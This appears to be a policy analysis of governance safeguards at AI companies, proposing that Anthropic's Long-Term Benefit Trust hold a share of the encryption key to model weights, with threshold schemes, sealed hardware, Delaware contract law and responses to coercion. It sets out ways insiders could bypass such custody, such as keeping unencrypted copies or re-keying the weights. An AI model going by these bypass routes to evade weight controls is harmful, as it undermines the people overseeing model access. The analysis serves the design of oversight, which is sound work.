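Henry Hansmann of Yale and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 to learn why some foundations do better than others. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leadership is from the company's, and found that companies performed better where the distance was greater. This counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards and Novo Nordisk's shared chair, at least on financial grounds. The causation could run the other way, though, because a foundation may take seats on the company's board when the company is already in trouble.

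The main limit on all this research is selection. Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already successful, while many weak companies fail before anyone could donate them. Foundations also often have rules against selling, which makes their companies more likely to count as survivors. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind, and 10 of each go bankrupt over a few decades. If rivals buy 40 of the ordinary companies but only 5 of the foundation-owned ones, then 50 ordinary companies and 85 foundation-owned ones count as survivors, even though both groups were equally likely to fail.

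Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of similar age, size and industry, but they cannot assign owners at random. The Danish companies also differ from Anthropic in how they fund investment. A brewer can pay for most of its investment out of its own profits, while an AI company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power needs lenders and investors to keep funding it. Long survival also does not show that a company kept to its purpose.

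### Why some held and others gave way

Five bodies are too few to separate one cause from another, but their records do suggest which protections matter most to a keyholder.

Staff opposed the controlling body in both cases where it backed down. OpenAI's staff could leave together within days and take their skills with them. Hershey's staff could not leave so easily, but they could vote, and the attorney general wanted their votes. Novo Nordisk's Foundation faced no comparable revolt, and a drug company keeps its patents and factories when people resign. Anthropic is much more like OpenAI than Novo Nordisk in this respect. If its trustees meant to refuse an important request, they would need to explain their reasons to the staff early, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

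The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted quickly and decisively because it controlled every board seat. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also had complete legal control in 2023, but they still had to reinstate the CEO they had fired. The Anthropic Trust has less control than either, since it elects four of the seven directors and needs a board committee's consent for one of those four. This would matter less if the trustees held a share of the key to the model weights, because they could withhold it without the board's help.

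Outside enforcers changed the result in two cases. Without the two attorneys general, OpenAI's nonprofit would probably have given up control in 2025, and without Fisher, Hershey's trustees would probably have sold. In both cases the controlling body itself wanted to give up control, so trustees' good intentions at the start are not a reliable safeguard. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, and the parties known to have a right to enforce its terms are the company and its larger stockholders. A custody agreement could partly make up for this by giving a regulator or an independent organisation the right to sue if the trustees handed over their key share or stopped checking requests.

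Having its own money helps a controlling body only if that money does not depend on the body's decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion in assets at the end of the year, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit can now afford any lawyer or engineer it wants. But nearly all of that wealth is a claim on OpenAI's stock, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. Anthropic's trustees avoid that conflict because they own no stock, but they have no known endowment. A few million dollars a year would pay for a small technical staff to examine requests, and it could come from a fund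 that held no Anthropic stock and that the company could not cut.

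## How a trust could hold a key share in practice

No frontier AI developer is known to have given an outside body a share of the key to its weights. Some require more than one person to approve access, but the approvers appear to be their own staff.

### Who can authorise access now

When Anthropic raised its security level for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls. One was two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, which gives security staff more time to notice a large transfer. OpenAI said in 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage for its sensitive weights.

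Neither announcement explained who appoints the approvers or whether a senior executive can overrule them. Two-party approval works well against one disloyal employee but is weaker against insider capture, because a chief executive who can choose both approvers can choose two who will agree. The Anthropic policy in force in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop.

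Approval of this kind is also usually a software setting, so an administrator with enough authority can change it, but no administrator can supply a missing key share.

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove any employee, so the trustees could not solve the problem by replacing the approvers. If executives held key shares, the trustees would have to work with whichever executives the company employed.

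### What a key share would protect

A key share is most useful if nobody ever sees the whole key. With sealed hardware, loading a model onto a new machine could work as follows:

1. The company stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. The new machine sends the keyholders a signed report from its processor, which identifies the software it is running.
3. Each keyholder checks the report and the reason for the request.
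4. A keyholder who agrees sends the key share directly to the sealed part of that processor, encrypted so that nothing else can read it.
5. Once enough shares arrive, the processor rebuilds the key, unlocks the weights inside the sealed area and erases the key.

Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a study of similar sealed systems in 2025, but it did not cover outside keyholders. The table shows what the trustees could achieve by withholding their share, assuming nobody could unlock the weights without it.

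| Situation | Effect of withholding the share |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the encrypted file | The copy is useless |
| The company wants to load the model onto new machines | The loading cannot go ahead |
| The model is already running | It keeps running until the machine restarts or its permission expires |
| Staff retrain a model that is already unlocked | None, unless the training system also locks the new version |
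| Someone kept an unencrypted copy | None |
| An executive misuses the model through its normal interface | None |

Retraining makes custody particularly difficult. Training systems regularly save copies of a model so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Custody therefore has to begin when training begins, with the system encrypting each copy as it saves it. Otherwise, the engineers running the training will have unencrypted weights before the keyholders receive any request.

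The hardware would also have to work in many places. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, in addition to its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These five suppliers use several kinds of chip. If one kind could not keep the weights sealed, anyone wanting an unlocked copy would try to load the model on it.

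Permission that expires could extend the trustees' control to models that are already running. For example, each machine could need new approval every seven days and erase the weights if it wasn't approved. If the trustees discovered a misuse at a random point in the week and refused the next renewal, the model would run for another three and a half days on average. A shorter period would stop the model sooner but increase the risk of a missed renewal cutting off hospitals and other customers.

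No design can prove that the company has kept no other copy of the weights. An auditor can confirm that a file is encrypted, but someone could have copied the weights before they were encrypted. The trustees would have to rely on inspections, staff who report violations, and the company's legal promises.

### Do the Trust's purpose and powers cover custody?

The Trust's purpose is probably broad enough to cover holding a key share. In its registration statement, Anthropic says it created the Trust to help ensure that the company "is managed in a manner that responsibly balances its goals" as a public benefit corporation. Preventing secret or reckless use of a model fits that description. It also fits the reason Anthropic gave for the Trust in 2023, which was that the public benefit form lets directors consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it.

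The trustees' known powers do not include holding keys. A court might accept that trustees can hold whatever they need to carry out their purpose, but relying on that in an emergency would be unwise. The Trust Agreement should expressly let the trustees hold a key share, pay a custodian and refuse a request.

Adding these powers would probably be a material change to the Trust. If the listing did not alter the rules that Morley and colleagues describe, such a change needs the stockholders' approval, and the founders' Class F share would probably decide the vote. The founders would then have to agree to a check on themselves. They might do so voluntarily, or because a regulator or a large customer insisted.

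### Charter clause or contract

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Requiring an outsider's consent before the company can use its main product limits the board's authority, so the requirement needs a firm legal basis.

The most secure option would be a charter clause that bars the company from unlocking certain models without the Trust's consent and that can't be changed without a separate vote of the Class T share. The clause would also be public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, used copies of the charter and its earlier versions obtained from the State of Delaware. But a charter amendment normally needs approval from the board and then the stockholders, which again gives the founders the decisive vote.

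The alternative is a contract, but Delaware's Court of Chancery cast doubt on such contracts in February 2024, in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. The bank had agreed to get its founder's approval before taking 18 categories of action, including hiring senior officers and issuing stock. The court held that these approval rights violated section 141(a) because they took decisions away from the board by contract. It noted that the bank could have achieved most of this through its charter.

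The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18). This lets a corporation promise its present or future stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with the consent of named people or bodies. It has four main limits:

- The other party must be a present or prospective stockholder, contracting in that capacity. The trustees qualify because they hold the Class T share. An outside institution without stock does not, but the company's contract with the trustees could require the institution's consent as well.
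- The corporation must receive something in return, although the board decides how much is enough. The trustees' promise to examine requests promptly might do.
- A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, or if it would be unlawful in a charter. A right to consent to the unlocking of weights should pass this test, since section 141(a) itself allows charters to limit the board.
- Directors keep their fiduciary duties, so a stockholder could still argue that they were disloyal in signing the contract.

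A contract needs only the board's approval, so the Trust's directors could in principle approve it by four votes to three. That would be awkward, because they would be giving a power to the body that can remove them. A contract that some of the other directors also supported would be easier to defend in court, and staff would be more likely to respect it.

Whether the terms are in a charter or a contract, they should settle:

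- which models and which actions require the Trust's share
- that the company will keep no unencrypted copies, and will not encrypt the weights under a new key without the Trust's consent
- what the company must tell the trustees with each request, even if a customer's affairs are confidential
- on what grounds the trustees may refuse
- how long they have to answer, and what happens if they do not
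- what becomes of the key share if the Trust ends or the Class T share changes hands.

The grounds for refusal affect the trustees' power as much as the number of shares does. If they may refuse only on "reasonable" grounds, the company can ask a judge to find a refusal unreasonable. If they may refuse whenever they honestly believe unlocking would harm the mission, a judge has much less to review. The broader wording is dangerous for routine repairs but more appropriate when the company wants to give a copy of the weights to someone else.

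Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. In a deed amending the board's trust agreement, the companies funding the trust commit that they "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions (Oversight Board, 2023). This is weaker than a promise to follow them, so a custody agreement should include a promise that the company *will not* unlock a model without consent.

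### Who could obtain an injunction

A key share changes who has to go to court. Without one, trustees who want to stop a transfer must persuade a court to act before the copying finishes. If the trustees hold a share needed to unlock the weights and refuse to release it, the company has to go to court while the weights stay locked.

The trustees would still need a court if the company tried to bypass the lock, such as by keeping a secret copy or encrypting the weights under a new key. As parties to the custody agreement, they could ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it. To get a preliminary injunction, they would have to show that they would probably win at trial, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that this harm outweighed the harm an injunction would do to the company. Delaware courts often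 accept a contract clause agreeing in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm. The court can also issue a temporary restraining order on a weaker case, sometimes within a day or two.

The outside institution could sue if the agreement made it a party or gave it the right to sue, but a member of the public could not. Stockholders who met the ownership threshold could sue directors for neglecting the mission, but they would face the safe harbour for directors' decisions and would rarely learn of a secret transfer in time.

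If the trustees had promised to release their share under certain conditions and then refused, the company could go to the same court, and a judge could order them to release it. Stockholder groups that can enforce the Trust Agreement might also seek an order if the trustees had broken its terms.

### One share for the Trust or one for each trustee

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the five trustees vote their single Class T share as a unit. They could hold a single key share in a similar way, by splitting it into five pieces, one for each trustee, so that any three trustees could combine their pieces to rebuild it.

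Giving each of the five trustees a full share in the main scheme causes problems. If four other keyholders had one share each, there would be nine shares. With a threshold of six, those four could unlock the model with only two trustees, even if the other three objected. With a threshold of seven, they would need three trustees, but the five trustees together would still need only two of the other keyholders. Splitting a single share among the trustees keeps the Trust's internal decisions separate from the balance between the Trust and the other keyholders.

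#### When trustees change

The Trust's membership changed seven times between December 2023 and October 2026. A trustee who stored a piece of the share at home could keep a copy after leaving. The remaining trustees could generate new pieces that would not combine with the old ones, but three former trustees who had kept theirs could still rebuild the Trust's old share. To make the old pieces useless, the keyholders would also have to replace the shares of the main key and, from time to time, encrypt the weights under a new key.

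An institutional trustee would make this simpler. A bank or trust company could keep the whole share in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret without revealing it. Each trustee would have only a card for authorising the device, and the institution would cancel the card when the trustee left. It would also adjust the majority when positions were vacant, so if two of five trustees left, approval would require two of the remaining three instead of all three.

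The Trust's existing administrative trustee would have to take on a much larger role, or the trustees would need to hire someone else. The Oversight Board's trust, which has a corporate trustee and changes its terms by published deed, shows that an institution can provide continuity while the people making the decisions change.

The institution should hold only the key share, not the Class T share. loops found that Anthropic's charter in October 2026 made a specific exception so that the Trust's entry into the Voting Agreement did not count as a transfer of its stock. Without a similar exception, moving the Class T share to a new custodian might count as a transfer and put the Trust's right to elect directors in doubt.

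ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, already relies on outside keyholders. It keeps the master key for its naming system in secure devices at two American sites. Seven volunteers from outside the organisation are assigned to each site, and at least three must attend before anyone can use the key there. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a session because a safe would not open. The delay caused little trouble because ICANN schedules these sessions well ahead of need, but an AI company may need to repair a model within hours.

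#### Response times and technical advice

Large AI companies constantly replace broken servers and add new ones, so the trustees could not approve every machine separately. They would have to give standing permission for routine loading, limited to a named model, approved software and a fixed period. The institution's staff could check day and night that each request met those conditions. The trustees would decide only on unusual requests, such as unlocking a new model or sending a copy to another company.

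The agreement also has to specify what happens when the trustees don't respond to a request. If the company can go ahead without an answer, the trustees' key share gives them little more than a right to be notified. But if a missing answer counts as a refusal, a trustee's illness or a vacancy could shut down the company's products. As a compromise, the agreement could let engineers repair a model on machines that already run it, but not copy it anywhere else, until the trustees reply.

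Delay would harm Anthropic in ways beyond lost sales. According to thezvi, the registration statement presents using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A refusal to unlock an internal research model could therefore slow the development of later models. The trustees would be under great pressure to approve such requests quickly, even though a careful check would be most useful for a powerful model that few people outside the company have examined.

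The trustees would need technical advice from someone other than the people making the request. thezvi expects Anthropic to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. These evaluators might already know the model well enough to advise the trustees within hours. But the company would have to let them speak to the trustees without asking permission, and the trustees should be able to consult someone else if the evaluators depended on the company for future work.

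#### Liability

Trustees could cause harm by refusing a request, since a hospital might lose a service it relied on, or by agreeing to one, since a released model might help someone commit a serious crime. Delaware trust law lets a trust agreement protect trustees from liability except for their own wilful misconduct. It also lets an institution follow the directions of designated advisers with similar protection. A bank would probably insist on these terms before accepting the job, but it would then keep the share secure without independently judging requests.

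Trust law would not settle every claim. If the charter gave the trustees some of the board's authority, section 141(a) could also give them the matching duties. A 2025 Delaware law treats anyone entitled to choose a majority of a company's directors as a controlling stockholder, with duties to the other stockholders. It is debatable whether this covers the Trust, because it needs a committee's consent to choose one of its four directors. The same law protects controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

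According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic already warns investors that its public benefit purpose may cost them money. The company would still have to disclose the new arrangement, since few investors would guess from that warning that outsiders could keep its main product locked.

The trustees would also need insurance or a promise that someone else would pay their legal costs. If the company made that promise, it could dispute the bill after the trustees refused something it wanted. Insurance paid for several years in advance would give the company less leverage.

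#### Coercion and government orders

The trustees' names are public, so criminals or a foreign intelligence service would know whom to threaten. A trustee with a card at home might hand it over to protect a child. Keeping the share inside an institution helps, because a thief would need three cards and would also have to get a false request past the institution's staff. The institution could telephone trustees on known numbers and require two of them to appear in person for the most serious requests, so that an imitated voice would not be enough. It could also agree with the trustees on a phrase that means one of them is acting under threat.

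An American court could order the company and the trustees to unlock a model, and trustees who refused could face fines or prison. The Defense Production Act gives the president wide powers to direct industry for national defence, but it is unsettled whether those powers would cover model weights. An American court would find it harder to compel an outside institution in another country, though that institution's own government could pressure it.

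Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about limits on military use, and there is no public sign that the government demanded the weights. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a 27 August 2026 ruling by a federal court in California that the department's supply-chain designation of the company was unlawful retaliation. That ruling came after the government had acted. If the government obtained a copy of the weights, a court could later order it to delete them, but outsiders could not easily confirm that it had.

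A custody agreement should therefore give the trustees time to challenge an order without encouraging them to defy the courts. The trustees could promise to obey a final court order, and to notify the other keyholders of any demand unless the law forbids it. This would keep a frightened executive from giving up the weights in response to an informal request. It would not protect them from a government that had the legal authority to take them and was willing to wait for the courts.

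### Five shares with a threshold of four

Suppose Anthropic splits the key into five shares, and any four can unlock the model. The chief executive, the head of security, the board, the Trust and an outside institution hold one each.

Six combinations of keyholders can reach the threshold of four shares: all five together, or any of the five groups of four. Any two keyholders can block access by withholding their shares, because only three shares then remain. The Trust needs one other keyholder to join it in blocking, since the remaining four can unlock the model without it.

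To give the Trust a veto, Anthropic could lock the weights twice. The first lock would open only with the Trust's share, and the second would need any three of the other four. Unlocking would still take four shares, but one would always have to be the Trust's. Of the six combinations that worked before, only the one in which everyone except the Trust agrees would stop working.

That seems a small change, and it would be small if the five keyholders decided independently. They do not. The chief executive can normally dismiss the head of security, so it is safer to count the two executives as one decision. The Trust can elect and remove most of the board, which is a reason to count those two together as well. Three groups remain:

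- the two executives, with two shares
- the Trust and the board, with two shares
- the outside institution, with one share.

The executives need the Trust and the board to reach four shares, and vice versa, so either pair can block the other. The institution's share never changes the outcome, because if both pairs agree, they already have four shares, and if they disagree, neither can reach more than three with the institution's help. The five keyholders therefore make only two independent decisions. The mandatory share would also add nothing, because the Trust and the board can already block together.

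Since the listing, however, the board might side with the founders, who choose three of the seven directors. A committee that includes Daniela Amodei must also consent to the seventh. The executives and the board would then have three shares between them and could get the fourth they need by persuading either the Trust or the outside institution.

| Who acts together | Who can unlock | Who can block |
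|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any four | Any two |
| The two executives; the Trust and the board | The two pairs together | Either pair |
| The two executives and the board | Those three, with either the Trust or the institution | Those three, or the Trust and the institution together |

In this last case the mandatory share matters a great deal. Suppose that the Trust and the institution would each wrongly approve an improper request one time in ten, and wrongly refuse a proper one equally often. If they judge independently, the results are:

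| Consent that management needs | Improper requests approved | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Either the Trust or the institution | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.1² = 1% |
| The Trust | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 0.1² = 1% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |

A second outside keyholder makes the scheme less safe than the Trust's veto alone if management can choose which of the two to ask.

The terms of the board's share therefore need to specify who decides how to use it. If the full board decides, the founders may be able to influence the decision. If the safety and risk committee decides, it will probably use the share as the Trust wants, because in October The Standard named as the committee's members two directors whom the Trust had elected. Anthropic could avoid the problem by giving the board no share and relying on the board's ordinary authority over the executives.

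The outside institution also has to be independent in practice. A cloud supplier would have a financial interest in keeping Anthropic's models running, and a government agency might want the weights itself. A university or a specialist custodian might be better, if Anthropic could not dismiss it or cut its fees after a refusal.

### A veto, a notice right or one vote among several

| Role | What the Trust could do | Main weakness | Changes to documents |
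|---|---|---|---|
| Notice right | Learn of a request before anyone unlocks the weights, then question executives and press directors to act | It cannot stop the unlocking itself | Confirm that the earlier notice right survived and extend it to unlocking; fix a minimum notice period; prevent the company from using customer confidentiality to withhold notice |
| One vote among several | Block with an ally | Linked keyholders can outvote it | Custody agreement under section 122(18); power in the Trust Agreement to hold a share and pay a custodian; rules for trustees' votes and vacancies; access to technical advice; insurance |
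| Veto | Block alone | Trustees who are slow, mistaken or under pressure can stop useful work | All the changes for a vote, plus a charter clause protected by a Class T vote; a ban on unencrypted copies and new keys without consent; an emergency procedure; protection of the share if stockholders override the Trust |

The notice right is the easiest to add, since the October charter already contained one for transfers of sufficiently capable models. It would work best if the key system sent the notice automatically, so that notice did not depend on an executive who might want to hide the request. But the trustees would still have to act through the board, which would be too slow to prevent a transfer that began the same night.

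With one vote among several, the Trust takes part in the decision without every repair depending on it. The vote's value depends almost entirely on how independent the other keyholders are. In the example, once some of them acted together, the Trust's vote was either redundant or easy to bypass.

A veto remains useful when the other keyholders are linked, but far more then depends on the trustees. Fortune reports that Sam Altman selected the current board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a model's release. Jesse Fried told the magazine that the people in charge are no more constrained than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, although he does not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon. A veto can therefore be ineffective if its holders owe their positions to management, and it can give them too much power if nobody can correct them.

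The case for a veto is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm. Mistakes in copying weights to another company or replacing the master key can't be undone, and neither task is normally urgent. The case is weaker for routine loading of weights, because the company may need it within minutes and can often shut a machine down again. Anthropic could require the Trust's share for such copies and new master keys, use several keyholders to release new models, and automatically notify the trustees of routine loading.

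The sealed hardware would have to enforce these distinctions. If a permission for routine loading also let an engineer export the weights, an executive could avoid the veto by describing a transfer as maintenance.
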